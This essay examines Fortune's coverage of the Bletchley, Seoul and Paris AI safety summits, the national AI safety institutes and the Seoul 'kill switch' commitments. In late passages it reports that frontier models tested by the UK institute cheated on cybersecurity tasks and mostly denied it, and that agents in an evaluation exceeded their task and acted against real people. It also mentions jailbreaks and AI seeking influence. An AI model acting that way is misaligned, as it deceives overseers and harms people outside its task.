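# Fortune's coverage of the international AI safety summits, from Bletchley to Paris

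## The three summits and the kinds of article Fortune published about them

At the international AI safety summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain ran the second from Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. Fortune, an American business magazine, covered all three. Some of its articles are opinion columns, some are news stories by its own reporters, and some come from news agencies, so they can differ greatly in how much they show about the magazine's own view of a summit.

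### Dates, hosts and documents

The first summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. About 150 representatives of governments, industry, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*. They included Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, according to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the summit's main document, a statement on AI's promise and risks called the Bletchley Declaration.

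*France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reports that attendance at Bletchley was capped at 100 people, which is lower than the host's count. The cap matches an estimate from about two weeks before the summit, when Milligan and Deutsch (2023) wrote in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that some 100 people from 28 nations would attend. The host's count is probably better because it dates from after the event.

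South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video meeting of heads of government. On the second, digital ministers met in person in Seoul. The main document was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. Fewer people attended than at Bletchley, as would be expected with half the summit held by video. The news site Semafor took the lower attendance as a sign of declining interest in safety, whereas CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* attributed it to the "mini summit" format.

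France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, reported more than 40 heads of state and government. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the main document, a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

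The summit series continued in New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. France has since returned to the word "safety". On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron's office released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement.

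### Frontier AI and voluntary commitments

The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI. In *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown quote the British government's definition of it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative to other models, so it covers different systems each year. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, met the definition then but no longer does.

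The definition also narrowed the agenda. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Britain limited the summit to foundation models at the research frontier, meaning broad tools that people can adapt to many uses. That excluded most of the software that banks, employers and police forces were already using. This choice led to much of the quarrel at Bletchley. Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, described tensions between people worried about supposed existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and those worried about discrimination and misinformation in the near term.

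A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. A company has reason to keep it because breaking it could damage the company's reputation and perhaps lead to a law. The summits adopted a practice already in use. When SecurityWeek, a computer security publication, reported the non-binding pledges made at Seoul, it noted that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that had agreed to the White House's voluntary safeguards in 2023. Seven developers also published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before Bletchley opened.

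The obvious alternative to voluntary commitments was legislation, and in 2023 the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to pull the company out of Europe if it could not comply with the act, then withdrew the threat. Governments could get voluntary commitments within weeks and avoid that kind of fight. But according to the UK government's summary, multiple participants at Bletchley suggested that existing commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.

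### Why 2023, and what Fortune's readers already knew

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, public discussion of AI governance shifted sharply towards existential or catastrophic risk within a year, partly because of the influence of US technology companies. Leading AI researchers had by then worked on safety for more than a decade. CSIS notes that senior policymakers came to the subject late, having previously discussed AI mostly in terms of ethics.

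Sunak gave his own reasons in a speech on 26 October 2023. He argued that better chips and more computing power were making AI develop at unprecedented speed, and that nobody could seize its benefits without dealing with its risks. Participants at the summit expected considerably more powerful models the following year and thought there was little time to act. Milligan and Deutsch reported that Sunak also wanted Britain to be at the forefront of AI.

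On 26 May 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, devoted a special edition of his newsletter to the argument about extreme risks from AI. *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023) began with the objections. Many experts found such risks outlandish. Some suspected that the technologists who warned of them were advertising their own products and drawing attention away from existing harms, such as biased software, the use of data without consent, underpaid data labellers and lost jobs.

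Kahn then explained why the worry was "becoming harder to ignore". In a 2022 survey, about half of the AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly including human extinction, above 10%, while a quarter put it at zero. Kahn did not say how many researchers responded, so his figures are better evidence of wide disagreement than of what the field believed. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had changed Hinton's mind, and he now thought people might accidentally invent dangerous superintelligence at any time in the next two decades.

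Most of the newsletter was about a paper that researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits had published the day before. The researchers proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, including mounting cyberattacks, deceiving and manipulating people, gaining access to weapons, building other AI systems, replicating themselves, and recognising when they are being tested. While a model was still in training, a company's internal checks might be enough if it shared the results with regulators, other laboratories and scientists. Before release, outside experts and auditors would also test the model. After release, monitoring would continue, with a system for reporting incidents like the one doctors use for the adverse effects of medicines. The researchers also wanted laboratories to be able to disconnect a misbehaving model from networks and shut it down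 quickly.

"I am not sure who is right here," Kahn wrote, but he thought any nonzero chance of extinction justified having at least a few smart people work on preventing it. He was pleased that competitors were cooperating at all, but doubted they could easily keep it up without a government-sponsored process. He also allowed that it might be most sensible to stop building more powerful systems until their makers understood how to control them. Anyone who had read him in May was therefore already familiar with outside testing and written safety procedures, which governments took up at Bletchley and Seoul. Kahn (2026) returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, under a headline about "existential" risks going mainstream.

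### Columns, staff reports and agency copy

Fortune writes for people who run companies or invest in them, judging by the titles of newsletters such as CEO Daily, CFO Daily, CIO Intelligence, and Term Sheet, which covers investment deals. These readers presumably care about a summit mainly for the rules it might produce and the investments announced around it.

The signed newsletter columns are the best evidence of Fortune's own view, though each is one writer's judgement and not an editorial position of the magazine. Kahn leads Eye on AI, a newsletter on how AI is shaping business. According to his Fortune biography, *Jeremy Kahn*, he works from London, spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining Fortune in 2019, and published a book on AI in 2024. Data Sheet was a daily newsletter on the business of technology that carried Meyer's (2023) assessment, *The Bletchley Declaration is no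 game changer*. Both men write in the first person and give their opinions of events.

Columns also appear quickly. Meyer's went online at 12:33 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 November 2023, with a day of the summit left, so he could not consider the plan for government testing of new models, which came on 2 November. Kahn (2025) had more information for *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road*, because he was in Paris and published on the evening of the closing day, after the leaders' speeches.

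A staff news report is based on the reporter's own work. Vivienne Walt, Fortune's Paris correspondent, went to events around the 2025 summit and talked to founders and investors, so Walt's article is evidence of what people said away from the official sessions. Fortune later corrected the article to remove quotations from a session held under the Chatham House Rule, which allows those present to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The other staff report, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024), came out before the ministers met in Seoul. In such reports, the writer's judgement shows mostly in the choice of facts and wording.

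Agency copy is text that a news agency writes and supplies to many outlets. Fortune marks it by putting the agency's name after the reporters' names in the byline, and four of the summit articles are marked this way. Bloomberg supplied the articles by Milligan and Deutsch and by Seal. The French agency AFP supplied the preview of the Paris summit by Rojas (2025), *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*. The Associated Press supplied the report by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. Agency reporting can be very good, and Bloomberg had seen the draft of the Bletchley communiqué two weeks early. But a reader who finds the same sentences in Fortune and in another paper still has only one source. The only thing such an article shows about Fortune is that an editor thought the story worth running.

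Headlines complicate this a little, because an outlet that republishes a story often writes its own, and Fortune may have written the one on the Associated Press report. It ends with "We have to cut red tape and we will", apparently as a quotation from Vance. Walt attributes almost the same sentence to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, so someone who read only the headline would probably credit the wrong politician.

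The table lists the nine articles found through searches. They are only a sample, so the number of each kind cannot be used to judge the balance of Fortune's coverage as a whole.

| Date | Author | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2023 | Kahn | Column, Eye on AI | Extreme risks and a proposal for testing models |
| 19 October 2023 | Milligan and Deutsch | Agency copy, Bloomberg | Draft of the Bletchley communiqué |
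| 1 November 2023 | Meyer | Column, Data Sheet | The Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Seal | Agency copy, Bloomberg | Elon Musk's conversation with Sunak |
| 21 May 2024 | Sloan | Staff news report | The companies' commitments at Seoul |
| 4 February 2025 | Rojas | Agency copy, AFP | Preview of the Paris summit |
| 11 February 2025 | Kahn | Column, Eye on AI | The change of focus at Paris |
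| 11 February 2025 | Adamson and Madhani | Agency copy, Associated Press | Vance's speech in Paris |
| 13 February 2025 | Walt | Staff news report | Europe's difficulty in keeping startups and talent |

Seoul has the least coverage in the sample, with one staff report and no column, so we have no direct evidence of what Fortune's columnists thought of the company pledges when they were new. Kahn described the pledges briefly in his Paris column, almost nine months later.

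## The Bletchley Declaration and the first AI safety institutes

David Meyer argued in his Data Sheet column that the Bletchley Declaration mostly recorded what governments understood about AI, that it contained few firm commitments, and that rival powers could hardly have agreed on more. He still thought it was a promising start because the meetings would be regular. Most of this is consistent with the summit's own documents, though rivalry explains less of the declaration's vagueness than Meyer suggested.

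### Meyer's argument against the documents

Meyer called the declaration "a pretty good snapshot" of how 28 countries and the EU saw AI's promise and risks. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mostly description. The signatories list where people already use AI, name cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and assign developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It also contains a short work plan, which Meyer did not discuss. The countries planned to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop their own policies in response, and support an international network of safety research. The next day they backed a first joint product, a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

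Meyer was glad that the text mentioned human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, because this addressed the concerns of people who worried more about AI's immediate effects than about a rogue superintelligence. The signatories called these issues urgent, but their work plan is explicitly an agenda for frontier risk, so they did little about the immediate harms beyond acknowledging them.

The snapshot was also negotiated, as Fortune's readers could have seen from a Bloomberg report by Milligan and Deutsch that the magazine ran two weeks earlier. The report covered a draft dated 16 October, and its headline was about Rishi Sunak's wish to have countries label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The final text included that phrase, but other wording was milder than in the draft.

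| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
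| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |

The third row shows the biggest change. The draft included the possibility that AI systems might themselves try to gain influence. The final version refers only generally to alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and does not use the word "dangerous". Bloomberg had seen the draft but not the negotiations, so we do not know who asked for the changes.

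Meyer's second point, that there was little "in the way of firm commitments and tangible measures", is right. The declaration has no budget, no monitoring body and no deadline, apart from a hope of meeting again in 2024. It uses "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" a total of five times. Participants did discuss firmer measures, according to the UK government's chair's summary. They considered whether governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and whether officials should test models early in training. They also discussed limits on how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants put all of these off to later summits.

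Meyer's explanation was that the declaration was the first of its kind and a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals" with conflicting legal systems, such as the US, the UK, the EU and China. The text offers some support for this, as the countries recognise that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". But if rivalry were the main obstacle, friendly governments should have been able to go much further. On 2 November, a group of them agreed on something more specific without China, and even that agreement is full of qualifications. Governments may not have wanted to bind themselves when they had only just begun to build expertise in AI.

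China took part in only some of the summit. Meyer quoted Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, who welcomed China's attendance but thought it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions of "like-minded countries". Meyer also cited a Financial Times report that several of the Chinese academics present had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration. He noted that this was not yet China's official position, but it is a reason not to assume that China kept the declaration from being stricter.

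Meyer contrasted the declaration's promise of a role for civil society groups with their complaint that they had been shut out. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported for TIME that selected groups did attend closed sessions. One delegate, Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, asked why the groups were mostly American and British, and said most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "complete industry capture" of the conversation, but welcomed what appeared to be a late decision to discuss nearer-term risks as well.

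Meyer was optimistic mostly because two more summits were planned, one in Korea six months later and one in France a year later. He hoped both would be as inclusive as the declaration promised. The Seoul summit took place on schedule and the Paris summit about three months late. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. Meyer was right that the meetings would continue, but their value also depended on whether later hosts would return to the postponed questions, and France chose a different emphasis.

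### What an AI safety institute is

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted both institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It can only investigate what it has access to and report what it finds, whereas a regulator can typically demand information from companies, order them to change a product and punish them if they refuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* quotes the British government's initial description of its institute, which would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. The government said evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities, but hoped they would give early warning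 of the most worrying risks.

The American institute worked in a similar way. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, described it in November 2024 as "not a regulator" and more like a government science laboratory, according to GovTech. In the same speech she argued that if nobody can certify an AI system as safe, its developer should not release it. These positions seem a little hard to reconcile, since a laboratory with no regulatory power cannot hold back a release.

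Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the summit's first day. British commentators thought this detracted from Sunak's own institute. Meyer was "not so sure", because the White House had been careful to mention that the two bodies would collaborate, and he did not see how anyone lost out. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, made much the same argument to Perrigo the next day: "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

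Meyer was right about the collaboration. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States among the institute's partners. The two governments signed a formal agreement on testing in April 2024, and their institutes later published joint work. But the commentators had a point about leadership. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to notify the federal government when training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. Britain had nothing comparable, and most of the leading developers were American.

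### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, after Meyer's column appeared, a smaller group met to discuss government testing of new models. It included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. It also included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

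The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments recognised their growing role in ensuring external testing of frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. The tests would look for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing expertise, share results with other countries where a model would be available, and work towards common standards. Britain contributed its new institute, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

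Until then developers had largely judged the safety of their own models, and Sunak presented the agreement as the end of that arrangement. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him as saying "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework" and described the agreement as non-binding. The statement's wording is weaker than Sunak's remark suggests, because governments only "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances" and no company promises to hand over a model. According to the chair's summary, however, the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and Britain welcomed their commitments to let its institute test models before deployment.

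Perrigo pointed out that Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed, if at all. He also did not say whether officials would receive a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or would only be able to send it questions through an interface. An institute with the weights can study a model much more thoroughly than one limited to an interface.

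The early record on access was poor. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, from the same year, is more positive but does not contradict this. It says the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies, with more to share in due course. The institute had also tested publicly available models, which it could do without the companies' cooperation, and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on them.

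### Fortune's articles about Elon Musk

None of the six Fortune pieces found on the Bletchley summit mentions the testing agreement. Two came out before the agreement existed. The other four, published from 2 to 6 November, are about Musk's conversation with Sunak on the evening of the summit's second day. Fortune may have reported the agreement in another article.

Of the four articles, Seal's Bloomberg report is closest to the summit's subject. Musk said regulation would be "annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing", and he praised Sunak for inviting China. He also predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", which the other three articles discussed.

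Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, gave the fullest account of the conversation. Musk expected a "universal high income" and an age of abundance. He thought AI would most likely be a force for good, but said the chance of it going bad was above zero. Taylor mentioned the declaration in a sentence near the end, though she wrote that countries signed it before the summit rather than on its first day.

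In *Elon Musk says AI will create a world*, Mollman (2023) contrasted Musk with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had argued on a podcast some weeks earlier that companies that become more productive grow richer, think of new things to do and hire more people. He thought workers were more likely to lose their jobs to someone using AI than to AI itself. Mollman wrote that Musk's conversation with Sunak took place at Bletchley Park, but it took place in London after the summit, as Taylor reported.

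The last of the four was *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, a newsletter for heads of human resources. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) noted that Musk had not explained how a universal high income would differ from a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They cited evidence on such payments, including a Denver project that gave homeless people $1,000 a month. The share of those participants sleeping on the streets fell to zero within six months.

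This selection had some use for business readers. Employment is a fair concern for them, Huang's argument is a serious reply to Musk's, and the newsletter tested a slogan against some data. But Musk gave no date for the end of work and little reason to believe in it, so executives could do little with his prediction. The testing agreement had more immediate consequences for anyone who built, bought or invested in frontier models, because it meant governments might test models before their release. The articles also left out Bengio's report, the launch of the British institute and the tougher policies that participants had postponed.

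Fortune also missed an obvious connection. On the day Musk spoke in favour of a referee, his own company attended the session on government testing. A reporter could have asked whether xAI would let the new British institute examine its models before release, and what Musk thought the institute should be able to do if it found something alarming.

### The institutes after Bletchley

Other countries soon followed Britain and the United States. Raimondo announced an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States took the chair, and China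 was again absent.

The network's members agreed to cooperate on research, good testing practice, interpreting results and including more countries. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. The network had also finished its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model's general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to add information from outside the material it was supposed to use. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is important for governments that hope to rely on each other's tests. Because anyone could already download Llama, the test didn't show whether companies would allow inspections of unreleased models.

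There had been progress on that question since Politico's report. GovTech reported that the US institute had recently tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reported that the American and British institutes had both released results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the meeting that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", though he wanted governments to be careful about how they did it.

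Fortune appears to have covered Amodei that day but not the meeting. Jackson (2024), in TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, credited Fortune with a quotation from Amodei's talk at the meeting, about people laughing when chatbots say something unpredictable. The Fortune article, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024), places the remark at Cerebral Valley, a separate AI conference in San Francisco on the same day. Hays reported Amodei's quarrel with Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had dismissed AI regulation as a restriction on mathematics. She noted that Amodei supported some regulation, but she did not mention the institutes or his call for mandatory tests.

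Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks before the meeting, and TIME reported that the effect on the American institute was unclear. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, a name meant to stress threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime over matters such as bias. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented this as a break with regulation, but kept voluntary testing of companies' models and put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on foreign AI systems. It is unclear whether the centre's work still follows that remit in late 2026.

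The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and still tests frontier models. Its recent research covers persuasion by chatbots and the cyber capabilities of openly available models, which the institute found to be four to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. In July 2026 it reported on whether five frontier models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five did, and most would not admit it when asked.

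Testing has itself become risky. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work.

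Access has also become a problem again. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the institute test new models, Anthropic's second such refusal in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But they warn that its approach is under threat because, three years after Bletchley, it still has no legal power to make a company share a model.

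## The Seoul commitments and the term "kill switch"

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they would set themselves. Fortune's headline called this a "kill switch", which was misleading. Dylan Sloan, who wrote the article, was more careful and doubted that the pledge would have much effect without legal force. The companies' conduct since then has mostly justified his doubts.

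### What the companies promised

Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The longest outcome covers identifying, assessing and managing risks. Another covers accountability, and companies must assign people and resources to the work. Under the last, transparency, companies should publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should also explain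 how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

To demonstrate that it was meeting these commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it measures severe risks and what it does when they grow. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed, so the pledge extended an existing practice to companies that had not adopted it.

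Each framework must contain risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it enough. A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place, or by where people will use the model. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the threshold, and give examples of intolerable situations. The threshold should also be clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed it.

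### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company is training a model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework sets the threshold at a model that could guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen. Halfway through training, the model correctly answers most of the questions on a written test. Under paragraph I, the company should assess this risk before release and, "as appropriate", during training. Under paragraph II, it must also judge how close the model is to the threshold.

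That is difficult, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from guiding a novice through it. Anthropic (2026) described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

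Suppose the company cautiously treats the threshold as crossed. Following paragraph III, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters and tightens security around the model's weights. Then it tests again. If the filters work and the company judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may finish the model and release it under paragraph IV. If testers can still get dangerous instructions out of the model, the company can try other safeguards. The last sentence of paragraph IV applies only if none of them works. In it, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

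The company itself sets the threshold, picks the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators and governments may contribute, but nobody outside the company has to approve its decisions.

### Sloan's report and its headline

Sloan's report appeared on the day the companies signed. It described the "so-called kill switch" as a policy of halting development of the most advanced models if they passed certain risk thresholds, and then quoted the clause. The description is slightly too strict, because a company can continue developing a model that passes a threshold if safeguards bring the risk back down. But anyone who read past the headline would have understood that the companies had agreed to a policy.

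A kill switch is normally a device that stops a running machine. The researchers in Kahn's 2023 newsletter wanted laboratories to have something like this for misbehaving models, and participants at Bletchley discussed an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The Seoul commitments require neither, and a company with an excellent off-switch could still break the pledge by releasing a model that it should have held back.

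Anthropic went further in the version of its framework in effect in 2025. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a released model, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and if it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. This policy is closer to a kill switch, but Anthropic adopted it on its own initiative.

The term "kill switch" conveys that the pledge includes a point at which a company must stop building or releasing a model, but it makes stopping sound quick and mechanical. In practice, managers would have to decide to stop after tests and arguments that could take months, while the company was losing money and competitors were catching up.

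The headline's "Terminator-style" is also too narrow. The pledge covers severe risks in general, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* gives the example of misuse by "bad actors". The frameworks that companies later wrote most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some, including those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, also cover loss of control over AI, so the headline had some basis.

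Other outlets used the phrase too. According to B360 Nepal's *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (2024), companies would have to "hit the kill switch" if risks were severe and intolerable. That wording at least makes the company the one that stops. The next day, the Indian site Firstpost ran a worse version, with a headline saying companies would "add a 'kill switch' to AI".

### Sloan's three objections

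Sloan pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight; the companies themselves called the commitments voluntary. He compared them unfavourably with President Biden's executive order, which had legal force. He also quoted an open letter, written after Bletchley, that asked for "enforceable regulatory mandates".

The pledge is even looser than Sloan suggested. According to its introduction, the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve with the science if the companies explain the changes publicly. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise that promise too.

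Sloan also objected that nobody had defined specific thresholds. Tech Monitor likewise reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Sloan did not mention the rules for setting thresholds, which partly answer his objection. The immature science of testing models was also a reason to leave the details open in 2024. But a company that sets its own threshold can make it very lenient. For example, xAI's later framework allowed a model's release only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can check this threshold, but it is not very reassuring.

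His remaining objection was that companies that had not signed would not be bound. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is not among the 20 signatories.

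This objection turned out to matter most, because competitors also affect whether signatories keep their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold, an anti-regulatory political climate, and higher-level safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

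*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the old pledge was never absolute. An "escape clause" in a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

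Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic kept its existing protections and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They also thought it better for the company to be honest than to retain a promise it would not follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

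The Seoul text has no exception for competitors, but Anthropic explained itself publicly, as the introduction requires, so it can argue that it stayed within the commitments. If that argument is right, a company can drop its promise to stop whenever it wants.

### The case for a voluntary pledge

The best reply to Sloan is that other people can check whether a company keeps a published promise. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

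The pledge only works if somebody reads the companies' frameworks. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the pledge more real than almost any other kind of commitment. But it said people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained and might not notice if a company published a meaningless one. It also criticized the pledge for not covering companies' internal use of their own models.

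Yoshua Bengio took a position between Sloan's and Garfinkel's. He welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks and called the pledge an important step towards international governance, but he said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". This quotation was in the UK government's press release that day, and it would have helped Sloan's readers because it came from a supporter of the pledge who agreed that it was not enough.

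### Errors in the report and the French deadline

Sloan twice dated the Bletchley summit to October 2023 instead of November. He called the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, the "Frontier Model Foundation". He also dated the Seoul meeting to both "this morning" and "yesterday". None of these slips affects his argument.

His account of what would happen before the French summit is more misleading. He wrote that participants said they would by then have formal definitions of the "risk benchmarks that would require regulatory action". This seems to combine two different promises. The companies had promised to publish their own thresholds, which would determine only their own actions.

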